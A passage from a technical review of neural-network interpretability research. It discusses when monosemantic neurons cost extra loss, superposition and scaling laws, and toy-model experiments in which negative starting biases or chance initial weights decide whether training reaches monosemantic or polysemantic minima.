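The disadvantage also depends on the number of neurons. With two neurons that are free to fire together, a monosemantic network can use one for A and the other for B. Neither fires for C or D, so the best the network can do is give each a probability of 1/2, for a loss of (1/2) ln 2, or about 0.35. A shared code can let the first neuron fire for A and B and the second for A and C. Each feature then has its own pattern (both neurons for A, only the first for B, only the second for C, neither for D), and the loss approaches zero as the output weights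 grow. With three neurons, a monosemantic network can also bring its loss toward zero, by using one neuron each for A, B and C and none for D.

| Neurons | Loss with one feature per neuron | Loss with shared neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.35 | approaches 0 | 0.35 |
| 3 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 | none |

So the example shows that monosemanticity raises loss when there are too few neurons, but not that it does so at every width. This extra loss also doesn't always shrink as neurons are added. In the example, it grows with the second neuron and disappears with the third.

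### Anthropic's one-hot experiments

Bricken and colleagues initially hoped to build a language model without superposition. They expected it to have a higher loss, perhaps too high for practical use, but thought it would still be very useful for research. They tried several ways of making activations sparse during training. The most extreme was one-hot activation, where only one neuron in the layer is active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features. They concluded that the approach was not viable and that changes to the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model.

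The four-feature example explains why one-hot activation failed. A one-hot layer with k neurons can only be in k states. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally common features is present in each text, each feature determines the next word, and the layer has 100 neurons. A nearly monosemantic layer assigns 99 features a neuron each and the other 901 to the last neuron, so its loss is 0.901 × ln 901, or about 6.1. If each neuron covers ten features instead, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. Minimizing the loss therefore strongly favors polysemantic neurons.

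With 1,000 neurons, the monosemantic layer would lose nothing in this example. But real texts have many features at once, and a one-hot layer needs a separate neuron for each combination it distinguishes. Twenty independent features have more than a million combinations, so one-hot activation makes the shortage of neurons about as severe as possible. The experiments are good evidence against forcing activations to be one-hot, but much weaker evidence about wide layers in which many neurons can fire together. The conclusion about architectural changes in general is broader than the example supports.

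Bricken and colleagues add that under squared error, by contrast, monosemantic and polysemantic solutions may do equally well, and for some distributions of importance the monosemantic one may do better. In the four-feature example, the two networks have the same loss if we measure the squared error of the predicted probabilities. With one neuron for A, the error is 0 when A is present and (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3 otherwise, so the average is 1/2. With one neuron for A and B, the error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 on every text.

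If the four features have frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the neuron that fires only for A has a squared error of 0.37, which is lower than for any division of the features into pairs. Cross-entropy is still lower for a polysemantic neuron. It is 0.59 for a neuron that fires for either A or D, and therefore on half of all texts, against 0.61 for the neuron that fires only for A.

However, changing the loss function does not solve the problem in general. When two neurons can fire together and the features are equally common, the monosemantic network has a squared error of 1/4, while the shared code's error can still approach zero. In the quadratic model above, which also uses squared error, sharing gives a lower loss when features are rare. Developers also don't usually train language models on squared error, so solutions with equal squared error may have different cross-entropy.

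### Computing many features with few neurons

In most of these examples, the network only has to store features or read them back. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its width, so a layer can store far more features than it has neurons if few features are present at once. A network must also compute new features from old ones, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how many neurons this takes.

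In Adler and Shavit's main task, a network has to compute M pairwise ANDs of yes-or-no inputs, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog". With one neuron per AND, this takes M neurons. Each neuron adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Adler and Shavit construct a network that needs only on the order of √M log M neurons, with its inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition. They also prove that any network of this kind needs at least on the order of √(M log M). If we ignore the unknown constant factors, their construction computes a million ANDs with about 13,800 neurons instead of a million, and the lower bound is about 3,700.

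When each input feeds only a few ANDs, their construction gives each AND a random set of neurons. Each of the AND's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set when present, and a bias of −1 leaves a positive value only if both are present. The next layer averages over the set. Other ANDs add noise to this average because the sets overlap, but the noise is small enough for the network to remove completely. Inputs that feed many ANDs need a different method.

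The lower bound comes from counting tasks. The weights must contain enough information to determine which task the network performs. The same M ANDs can be output in M! different orders, each a separate task. The weights therefore need at least log₂(M!) bits, which is roughly M log₂ M. A network with a fixed number of layers and k neurons per layer has on the order of k² weights. If each weight holds a constant number of bits, k² must be at least on the order of M log M. Adler and Shavit show that a bound of the same order holds even if the network is wrong on some fraction, below one half, of the relevant inputs.

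For a network of fixed width, this means that k neurons can compute at most on the order of k²/log k features in superposition, against k features with one neuron each. A monosemantic network would thus have to leave out most of the features whenever a task needs many more than k of them. But this conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- At most two inputs are present at once. Allowing v of them multiplies the number of neurons in the construction by up to a constant times v2ᵛ log m, where m is the number of inputs. With ten present, v2ᵛ is 10,240, which is enough to wipe out the saving for a million ANDs, unless someone finds a better construction.
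- The features are Boolean and the answers must be exact, whereas language models work with continuous quantities and tolerate errors.
- The lower bound applies to an architecture that can perform every task in the family when its weights change. Shi and colleagues point out that a network specialised for one task can be smaller. For instance, Hänni and colleagues constructed a network that computes all pairwise ANDs of d inputs with a number of neurons that grows roughly as √d, although there are about d²/2 outputs.

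Superposition greatly reduces the number of neurons needed to compute many ANDs, but it can't reduce the information in the weights by much. In the network with one neuron per AND, each neuron needs only two nonzero incoming weights and a bias, so a million ANDs take three million nonzero parameters. Specifying which two inputs feed each neuron takes about 2 log₂ m bits, so the whole network can be described in a number of bits within a constant factor of the lower bound. The extra size of this monosemantic network is mostly zeros, so how much it matters depends on whether storing and multiplying those zeros takes extra memory and compute.

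The construction also doesn't guarantee that training will find a shared solution. Adler and Shavit cite later work in which small networks learned their random-set technique through ordinary training. But Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active features. When trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it used five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for ten to twelve features.

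An earlier experiment seemed to show that such networks beat the solution that handles only half of the features, even under squared error. However, its task included an unintended mixing of the features, and the advantage disappeared when other researchers removed the mixing. A shared solution with a lower squared error may still exist, but training did not reach it.

### Superposition and scaling laws

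The loss of language models falls fairly regularly as they get larger, a pattern known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is an important cause of this pattern. If they are right, removing superposition from a language model of fixed width could raise its loss substantially.

They first trained toy networks that compress 10,240 features into between 8 and 1,024 dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. To control the amount of superposition, they varied the weight decay, a term in training that normally shrinks the weights at every step. With a weight decay of 0.1, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions. It represented all the features when the weight decay was negative, which pushed each feature's weight vector towards length 1.

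With little superposition, the loss was close to 4/3 times the summed frequencies of the dropped features, where 4/3 is the average squared strength of a feature that is present. How quickly the loss fell with width depended on how the frequencies were distributed. With strong superposition, the loss was lower at the same width and fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width for all three distributions they tried. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.2), their theory predicts that doubling the width lowers the loss by about half with superposition and by about 13% without it, so halving the loss without superposition would take 32 times the width.

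In this toy model, suppressing superposition raises the loss at fixed width. Weight decay is a somewhat imprecise way to show this, because Liu and colleagues found that too much of it also removes features that the network could have represented perfectly. But the loss closely matches the frequencies of the dropped features, which suggests that most of the increase comes from dropping them.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied how superposition in the trained toy network varies with width. They used 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with 50 present on average. Narrow networks represented some features and gave the others almost no weight, while networks above a critical width represented all of them. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The critical width grows roughly as E log(N/E), where N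 is the number of features and E is the average number present.

Guo and colleagues' approximations let us estimate how much dedicated dimensions increase the loss. At a width of 1,000, well above the critical width here, full superposition gives a loss of about 0.0009 per feature. Representing 1,000 features perfectly and dropping the other 9,000 gives about 0.0060, nearly seven times as much. This ratio depends on features being rare, because the loss in full superposition grows approximately with the square of E, while the loss from dropped features grows in proportion to E.

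For language models, the evidence is only observational. Liu and colleagues studied four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In each model, they examined the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for each token (a word or part of a word). Every token had a nonzero vector in this matrix, and there were many more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors had to overlap. The average squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width, as in the toy model. They also fitted the part of the loss that depends on model size to a power of the width and got an exponent of −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

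This does not show that removing superposition would raise a language model's loss at fixed width. All the models Liu and colleagues examined had strong superposition, and they did not train any with less for comparison. Their measurements also concern the output matrix, where overlap is unavoidable as long as each token has its own vector. They did not measure whether neurons in the hidden layers represent one feature or several.

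The exponent could match for other reasons too. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to the intermediate layers falls at a similar rate. They also cite a theory in which loss is inversely proportional to width because many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, although they think it applies mainly to overparameterized networks.

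A direct test would train language models of the same width and depth with different amounts of superposition and compare their losses. Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition may have improved the performance of nGPT, an architecture that keeps hidden states and the rows of weight matrices at a fixed length. But nGPT changes the training in other ways too, so its better results may have other causes. Liu and colleagues also suggest that language models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition could differ in how well they reason or respond to reinforcement learning. If so, a developer who found an interpretable minimum at equal loss would still need to check whether the model was worse in either respect.

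## Toy-model experiments with equal loss and different neurons

The theory leaves open whether training ever produces two networks of the same size and loss, one of which is much easier to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues found such networks in 2022, using artificial data whose features they had defined. Their study is still the most direct evidence that a nonlinear network can become more interpretable by reaching a different minimum with the same architecture.

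### The network and its tasks

Each example starts as a list f of N = 512 feature strengths. A feature is absent (strength 0) with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Most experiments use ε = 1/64, so an example contains eight features on average. The features are usually equally common, but the researchers repeated the main experiments with frequencies resembling those of words, where the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.1).

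The network does not receive this list. A fixed random matrix P compresses the 512 strengths into d = 64 numbers, x = Pf, much as an image or a text mixes many properties together. The network takes x as its input and computes

h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

where L₁ and L₂ are matrices of weights, b is the list of biases and h contains the activations of the k hidden neurons. The experimenters can choose k independently of the number of inputs and outputs. They mostly used k = 1,024, which is two neurons per feature, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain the polysemantic neurons in these networks.

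In the main task, the feature decoder, the network must recover the original 512 strengths, and the loss is the squared error summed over all of them. A network that always output 0 would have an average loss of 512 × 1/64 × 1/3, or about 2.67, since the average squared strength of a feature that is present is 1/3. In the re-projector task, the network must output Qf, where Q is a second random matrix that also compresses the features into 64 numbers. In the absolute-value task, the input combines two lists as P(f₁ − f₂), and the network must output the absolute difference |f₁ − f₂| for each feature.

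Let hᵢ(Fⱼ) be the activation of neuron i when feature j is present alone at strength 1. In symbols, the single-feature score described earlier is

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)))

where δ = 10⁻¹⁰ only prevents division by zero for neurons that never fire. Suppose a neuron responds with 0.6 to one feature and with 0.01 to each of three others. Its score is 0.6/0.63, or about 0.95, which is too low to count as monosemantic under the threshold of 0.999. A neuron that responds with 0.2 to one feature and 0.1 to each of 300 others scores 0.2/30.2, or about 0.007. The less interpretable networks in the study contain many neurons of this kind, which respond to most of the features.

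### Same loss, different neurons

The main experiment trained feature decoders with 1,024 neurons at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. All the networks reached the same loss, but those with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The other 4 had neurons that came close, with scores between 0.9 and 0.999. The networks with low learning rates had many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features.

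This result concerns "no cost" in the strictest sense, because the architecture and the number of neurons did not change. Jermyn and colleagues call the losses indistinguishable, though elsewhere they describe the loss as slightly lower at higher learning rates. This is the only difference they mention, and it favours the monosemantic networks. They compare training curves without stating a tolerance τ or the variation between repeated runs, so they could have missed a small difference. Every batch consisted of newly generated examples, so overfitting cannot have distorted the comparison.

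When features had word-like frequencies, higher learning rates again led to more monosemantic neurons at the same loss. The number of monosemantic neurons also kept rising after the loss had levelled off. The researchers attribute this to rare features, which take a long time to learn and hardly affect the average loss. If so, stopping training as soon as the loss levelled off would produce a network with almost the same loss but fewer monosemantic neurons, and the missing ones would be those for rare features.

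The researchers could explain in some detail how the most monosemantic decoders work. They could not explain the highly polysemantic ones, even though they knew every feature and tried several techniques, such as sorting the neurons by their firing patterns and holding individual neurons at fixed values. The choice of minimum therefore affected how much they could explain, although a high monosemanticity score does not guarantee that people can understand a network.

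### Starting from negative biases

In the trained decoders, the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training, in four steps:

1. They subtract 1 from every bias before training. The weighted sums that enter the neurons are typically around √ε = 0.125 in size at this stage, so no neuron fires.
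2. The gradient is now zero, since a small change to the weights of a silent ReLU neuron doesn't change the output. Training would stall here, so they apply weight decay to the biases alone. If it shrank them by 1% per step, a bias of −1 would reach −0.125 after about 207 steps.
3. Once the biases are close enough to zero, some neurons start to fire on some examples. These neurons have a nonzero gradient, and ordinary training takes over.
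4. Halfway through training, they switch the decay off, so that the network can settle into a minimum of the original loss.

With this procedure, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was about the same as before or slightly lower. The exact starting bias hardly mattered as long as it was below about −√ε. In that range, 30% to 50% of the neurons were monosemantic, which is 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. Above that threshold, the number dropped rapidly.

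The procedure also worked with GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, but only with a starting bias near −1 and initial weights small enough to keep the activations well below 1 in size. The researchers also tried SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons less polysemantic, but the networks behaved so differently that they stopped testing it.

A more common way to make neurons monosemantic is L1 regularisation, which here adds a penalty proportional to the total activation of the hidden neurons. The penalty favours minima in which few neurons fire. If it is too strong, the network performs the task worse, and if it is too weak, more neurons stay polysemantic. The best network trained with the penalty was about as monosemantic as one trained with negative starting biases, and its task loss was similar or slightly higher. But the penalty changes the loss that training minimises, so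 training generally doesn't reach a minimum of the task loss, whereas negative starting biases only affect which of those minima it reaches.

With the bias method, decay that is too fast makes the network more polysemantic, and decay that is too slow makes training take longer. Some training time is also spent in an initial phase in which no neurons fire. A reader of the study suggested measuring the largest weighted sum at the start and setting the biases just far enough below zero to cancel it, which would skip most of this phase.

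Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the monosemantic and polysemantic minima lie in separate basins. If a path of equal loss connected the two kinds of minima, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levels off, but in most runs it settled. This is weak evidence, because a network needs some push to move along a flat path, and batches of 8,192 examples average out most of the randomness that could provide one. Studies of mode connectivity search for a low-loss path between two networks, but the researchers did not do this with theirs.

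### What the neurons compute

A negative bias helps because it filters out interference between the 512 features, which share only 64 dimensions. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√64 = 0.125. When eight features are present at random strengths, their overlaps produce interference with a standard deviation of about √8 × 0.58 × 0.125 ≈ 0.2, where 0.58 is the root-mean-square strength of each one.

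If the feature's apparent strength is 0.2, the best guess for its true strength is close to 0, because interference often produces a value of this size and the feature is present in only one example out of 64. An apparent strength of 0.8 is four standard deviations above zero, so the feature is almost certainly present. In the trained decoder, the monosemantic neurons stayed off until a feature's strength reached about 0.4, or two standard deviations by this estimate. When the researchers lowered ε to 1/256, examples contained two features on average, which halves the estimated interference. The cutoff then fell to about 0.3.

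A single ReLU neuron can bend the output only once. If that bend suppresses weak signals, the output must be a straight line above the cutoff. A second neuron for the same feature adds another bend. The invented numbers below show the effect.

| Apparent strength z | One neuron: 1.5 × ReLU(z − 0.4) | Two neurons: 2 × ReLU(z − 0.4) − ReLU(z − 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
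| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With two neurons, the output is zero for weak signals, rises quickly where the feature's presence is uncertain, and follows the apparent strength once the feature is almost certainly present. Jermyn and colleagues found this pattern in features that had two monosemantic neurons, with the second bend at about 0.8 for ε = 1/64 and about 0.6 for ε = 1/256. The extra neuron therefore makes the estimate more accurate, which may be one reason adding neurons still lowers the loss slightly when there are already enough for every feature.

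The same estimate shows a weakness of the score r. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights point in its feature's direction and its bias is −0.4. Another feature presented alone would make the neuron fire only if their overlap exceeded 0.4, which is rare, so the neuron usually scores 1. With the same weights and a bias of 0, it would respond to about half of the other features and score about 0.04. But ordinary examples contain several features at once, and their combined interference would exceed 0.4 in about one example out of 40, while the neuron's own feature is present in only one out of 64. A neuron with a perfect score might therefore fire more often because of interference than because of its feature. Most of these false responses would be weak, so an observer could still trust a strong activation, though not a weak one.

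Even the most monosemantic decoders kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons with positive biases. When the input dimension d was 64, this group had exactly 65 neurons at every learning rate. Counted as the neurons with biases above 0.05, it had 33 when d was 32 and 130 when d was 128.

The polysemantic neurons jointly compute a nearly linear function, which makes a small correction to the output. A weak signal is probably interference, but there is some chance that the feature is present, so the best output is slightly above zero. The monosemantic neurons output exactly zero for weak signals, and the polysemantic neurons add a small amount in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. Positive biases keep most of the polysemantic neurons above the ReLU's cutoff. The outgoing weights make the effects of these biases nearly cancel, so the biases contribute less than 0.005 to each output.

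The researchers checked this by multiplying P by the weights into and out of these neurons, which gives the linear map from the true features to the group's outputs. The map comes about as close to returning every feature unchanged as 64 dimensions allow. Its singular values, which measure how much it stretches different directions, were all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03. An exact projection from 512 dimensions onto 64 would return 64/512 = 12.5% of a feature's strength on average, and the measured share was between 9% and 16% for most features. The 64-dimensional limit also explains why the group has about d members, since more neurons could not raise the map's rank above 64. The researchers do not know why the group is always slightly larger than d.

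The score r classifies all 65 neurons as polysemantic, but together they perform a single function that can be described in one sentence. A network can apparently be quite interpretable even if some of its neurons are polysemantic, as long as someone can work out what those neurons do as a group.

### Narrower and wider layers

All these results are for layers with more neurons than features. To see how much the results depend on this, Jermyn and colleagues trained decoders of different widths at the same learning rate. At each width, they compared a network whose biases started near zero with one whose biases started near −1. The network that started near −1 became more monosemantic.

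| Neurons | Neurons per feature | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with biases near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | 0.03 to 0.25 | No measurable difference |
| 256, 384 and 512 | 0.5 to 1 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | More than 1 | Lower |

The researchers conclude that, at least for the decoder, networks can be made more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when they have fewer neurons than features. The table supports this for the narrowest networks but not for those with 256 to 512 neurons, where the loss was slightly higher. The gain in interpretability is also limited in the narrow networks, because a decoder with 128 neurons can give at most a quarter of the features their own neuron, even if every neuron is monosemantic.

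The losses at 16 to 128 neurons may be equal because such small networks can do so little. Sixteen neurons dedicated to one feature each cover about 3% of the features, so most of the loss remains however the neurons are used, and a difference between two ways of using them could be too small to see. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. Their suggestion fits the results from 256 neurons upwards and agrees with the capacity argument of Scherlis and colleagues.

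With more than 512 neurons, the network that started with negative biases was more monosemantic and more accurate. The starting biases improved training at these widths, and the ordinary procedure ended in a slightly worse minimum. Incidental polysemanticity, the subject of *What Causes Polysemanticity?* by Lecomte et al., may contribute to such outcomes, though it would better explain neurons that respond to a few features than neurons that respond to most of them.

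Once the networks had more neurons than features, adding neurons lowered the loss very little, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept growing. The fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked when there was one neuron per feature. The researchers suspect that the largest networks would have reached a higher fraction with more training.

The researchers tried removing connections to reduce the compute that wider networks need. They chose the remaining connections at random before training and kept them fixed. Even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably, and dense networks did better than sparse ones that used the same compute. The interference estimate suggests one reason. The matrix P spreads each feature over all 64 inputs, so a neuron connected to only 32 of them has typical overlaps of 1/√32 ≈ 0.18 instead of 0.125, which increases its interference by about 40%.

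Fixed random wiring is a crude form of sparsity because it ignores which connections turn out to be useful. In preliminary experiments after the study, the researchers repeatedly removed the smallest weights and allowed new ones to grow, which worked much better than fixed wiring. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a related method for language models, which sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. This method makes it possible to widen a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. The failure of fixed wiring is therefore weak evidence against wide sparse networks in general.

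### Denser features and harder tasks

The decoder had the most monosemantic neurons at about ε = 1/32, where an example contains 16 features on average. The number of monosemantic neurons fell as features became more frequent, and almost none were left at about ε = 1/4. That is twice the frequency at which the average number of features present, Nε, equals the number of input dimensions.

This roughly matches a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. Exact recovery requires d to be at least on the order of Nε log(1/ε). If we ignore the unknown constant and use natural logarithms, this expression is 33 for ε = 1/64, 55 for ε = 1/32 and 89 for ε = 1/16. With 64 input dimensions, exact recovery would therefore become impossible between ε = 1/32 and ε = 1/16. Beyond that point, a network can only estimate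 the features approximately, and a cutoff separates real features from interference less well. The trained networks changed gradually, with the polysemantic neurons growing in number and strength while the monosemantic ones faded.

Very rare features also led to fewer monosemantic neurons, but this seems to be a training problem. When each feature appears so rarely, the network learns slowly, and the biases decay most of the way to zero before it has learned much. Slower decay produced more monosemantic neurons but required longer training.

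The re-projector, like the decoder, learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature across a range of learning rates. The decoder has a separate output for each feature, which might by itself encourage a separate neuron for each. The re-projector is a useful check on this because its 64 outputs are all mixtures of features.

In the absolute-value task, the minima no longer had equal loss. The more monosemantic a network was, the lower its loss. Jermyn and colleagues used 2,048 neurons for this task and, because some neurons respond to negative inputs, changed the score to add a neuron's responses to a feature and to its negative. Starting the biases at −1 still left several networks largely polysemantic, and making networks reliably monosemantic also required a higher learning rate or slower decay. The researchers think this is because the task takes longer to learn, so fast decay moves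 the biases through the useful range before the network has learned enough to benefit.

In this task, interpretability and performance did not conflict, yet training often missed the solution that was better in both respects. The right decay rate depends on how quickly the network learns the task, which a developer may not know in advance. The researchers suggest adding a penalty that pulls biases towards a negative value throughout training, which would make timing matter less. In preliminary tests, such penalties produced more monosemantic networks than starting the biases near zero did, but the tests did not establish how strong the penalty should be.

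### From toy networks to language models

Parts of the experimental setup may not carry over to language models. Nobody has a complete list of the features in natural text, so nobody can compute r for a language model's neurons. The experiments also use squared error, so they do not address the objection about cross-entropy that Bricken and colleagues, including the first author of the toy-model study, later raised.

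As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the study or a test of its bias method in a transformer. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites it as work on toy models and describes the wider question of whether to encourage monosemanticity as unsettled. It contrasts a study by Wang and colleagues, in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance, with one by Yan and colleagues, which found that monosemanticity correlates positively with a model's capacity.

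In a more recent toy experiment, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found monosemantic neurons without any intervention (*Revenge of Monosemanticity*, 2026). They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters, again using squared error as the loss. A different property of the input determined the right answer in each cluster. They tested whether a neuron's incoming weights pointed almost entirely in directions relevant to one cluster, and whether more than half of its activation energy (its mean squared activation, summed over the clusters) came from that cluster. About 10% of the active neurons passed both tests with ReLU, and about 42% with ReGLU, an activation function that multiplies two weighted sums after applying a ReLU to one of them.

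So the choice of activation function can change the proportion of monosemantic neurons considerably. But a threshold of one half is much looser than 0.999, and each example belongs to only one cluster, so clusters never occur together and can't interfere with each other as features do in the decoder. Abedsoltan and colleagues were also interested in how much data different methods need, and this comparison does not show that the networks had equal loss.

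*DUNE* (2026) splits up the neurons of a network that has already been trained. It groups the examples that activate a neuron by how the neuron's inputs contribute to its activation, then splits the neuron's incoming weights into subunits that add up to the original. Its tests include two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. The predictions stay the same because the subunits reproduce the original neurons. The method therefore describes the minimum that training reached and does not require finding another one.

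The most serious doubt about transferring the toy results is that real networks may have too few neurons. After the study appeared, a reader objected that a transformer's MLP layers probably have far fewer neurons than natural language has features. The researchers agreed that real networks probably have more features than neurons, but thought sparsity or gating might make it possible to add enough neurons to outnumber the important features without much extra computation. Only the unimportant features would then share neurons.

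The forum post *200 cop in mi exploring polysemanticity and superposition*, part of a list of open problems in interpretability, proposes, as a direct test, training a one- or two-layer language model with 100 times as many MLP neurons as there are dimensions in its residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. In theory, this should be enough for one neuron per feature. The post also notes that the model might instead use the extra room to learn ever more specialised features and pack them into shared neurons as before.

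Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, came fairly close to this test. They trained five-layer transformers on simple children's stories, with a residual stream of width 256 and up to 64 times as many MLP neurons per layer. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe the texts that activated it most, then use that description to predict whether the neuron fired on other texts. Random guessing would score 0.5.

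| MLP neurons per layer | Neurons allowed to fire at once | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | All | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| 1,024 | All | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 8,192 | All | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The model with 1,024 neurons has the same loss as the one with eight times as many, of which only eight can fire. This supports the weaker claim that an interpretable network can match the loss of an ordinary one if it has more neurons. Width alone helped much less. When all neurons could fire, the score rose only to 0.667 with 8,192 neurons per layer, 32 times the width of the residual stream.

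That result does not rule out the bias method. The MLP layers that Korznikov and colleagues describe have no biases, so the method of starting biases at −1 could not have been used. In the toy decoder, too, wide networks were much less monosemantic when their biases started near zero than when they started negative. An experiment closer to the toy study would add biases to the wide transformer, train it once with biases starting near zero and once with biases starting negative, and compare the loss and the neurons.

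## Experiments on what decides which minimum training reaches

In the toy decoder, the learning rate and the starting biases decided which of several equal-loss minima training reached. Other settings and chance can also decide it. The random initial weights make some solutions more likely than others, and so does the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

### Polysemantic neurons by chance

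Lecomte et al. attribute incidental polysemanticity to the random weights a network starts with. These weights make each neuron correlate slightly with some features, and training strengthens the useful correlations. If one neuron happens to be the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both, even though other neurons are free.

Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through this in a small network that has to reproduce its input. Each example contains exactly one of N features, at strength 1. Feature i has one weight for each of the k hidden neurons. The network uses this list of weights, Wᵢ, both to write the feature into the hidden layer and to read it back out. The hidden neurons have no activation function, so they can take negative values, but the outputs pass through a ReLU. The loss is

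Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ Σₘ |Wᵢₘ|]

where m runs over the neurons. The first term is zero when Wᵢ has length 1, which makes the feature's own output correct. The second is interference between features, and the third is an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations.

The penalty makes the neurons compete for each feature. Leaving out a constant factor, the first term pushes a weight w away from zero with a force of (1 − |Wᵢ|²)|w|, while the penalty pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with a force of λ. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. For example, if λ is 0.1 and a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.3 on two neurons, |Wᵢ|² is 0.73 and the threshold is about 0.37, so the 0.8 grows and the 0.3 shrinks. As the larger weight grows, the threshold rises too, until only one neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron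 that had the largest weight at the start. The time this takes is proportional to 1/λ, so a weaker penalty only delays the outcome. Lecomte et al. report that noise in the neurons, like regularisation, can produce incidental polysemanticity.

If one neuron represents two features, the outcome depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs are the same, each feature interferes with the other's readout, and the interference term shrinks both weights until the neuron no longer represents at least one of the features. If the signs are opposite, the product of the weights is negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero, so the features don't interfere and the neuron continues to represent both. It might take the value 1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes, as in the earlier example of two features stored in one number.

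In a network with k neurons, any two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/k. With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 pairs of features, so about 128 pairs should collide. Three features on one neuron count as three pairs, so these collisions involve only about 92 neurons. Half of the colliding pairs should have opposite signs, which gives about 64 polysemantic neurons. For N features, *Incidental polysemanticity* gives the general formula N²/(4k), which also yields 64 here. The simulations used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest of these networks and 4 for the largest. The simulated counts followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Lecomte later added that every weight in these runs ended at 0 or close to 1 or −1,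 so there was little doubt about which neuron represented which feature.

On this data, a network with 64 shared neurons has exactly the same loss as a network of the same size with none. An interpretable solution therefore exists with no increase in loss, and training misses it by chance. Adding neurons is an inefficient way to fix this, because with 512 features it would take 65,536 neurons to reduce the expected number of shared ones to one.

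Changing the course of training could take less compute. The preliminary report suggests copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same signal, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training further. The neuron's two features might then settle on different copies. If they settle independently, this should happen about half of the time, and one could repeat the procedure for pairs that still share a copy.

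### When features occur together

A reader of the preliminary report objected that its examples never contain two features at once, so sharing a neuron doesn't increase the loss. They predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared independently and often enough. Lecomte et al. replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction.

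The objection is right about the loss, because a shared neuron misses both features when they appear together. Each feature is present in one example out of 64, so each shared neuron adds about 2 × (1/64)², or 0.0005, to the expected squared error. For 64 shared neurons the total is about 0.03, compared with a loss of 8 for a network that always outputs 0. The monosemantic solution therefore has a slightly lower loss, and the two solutions count as equally good only if the tolerance τ is above about 0.03.

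Training may still leave both features on the same neuron. Suppose one feature gains a small weight δ on an unused neuron while its weight vector keeps length 1. On examples with both features, the squared error falls from 2 to about 2 − 2δ². But the L1 penalty rises in proportion to δ, which outweighs the fall in error when δ is small. The shared neuron therefore remains a local minimum, and training needs a large enough disturbance to leave it. A smaller disturbance is enough when the features occur together more often, which partly supports the reader's prediction.

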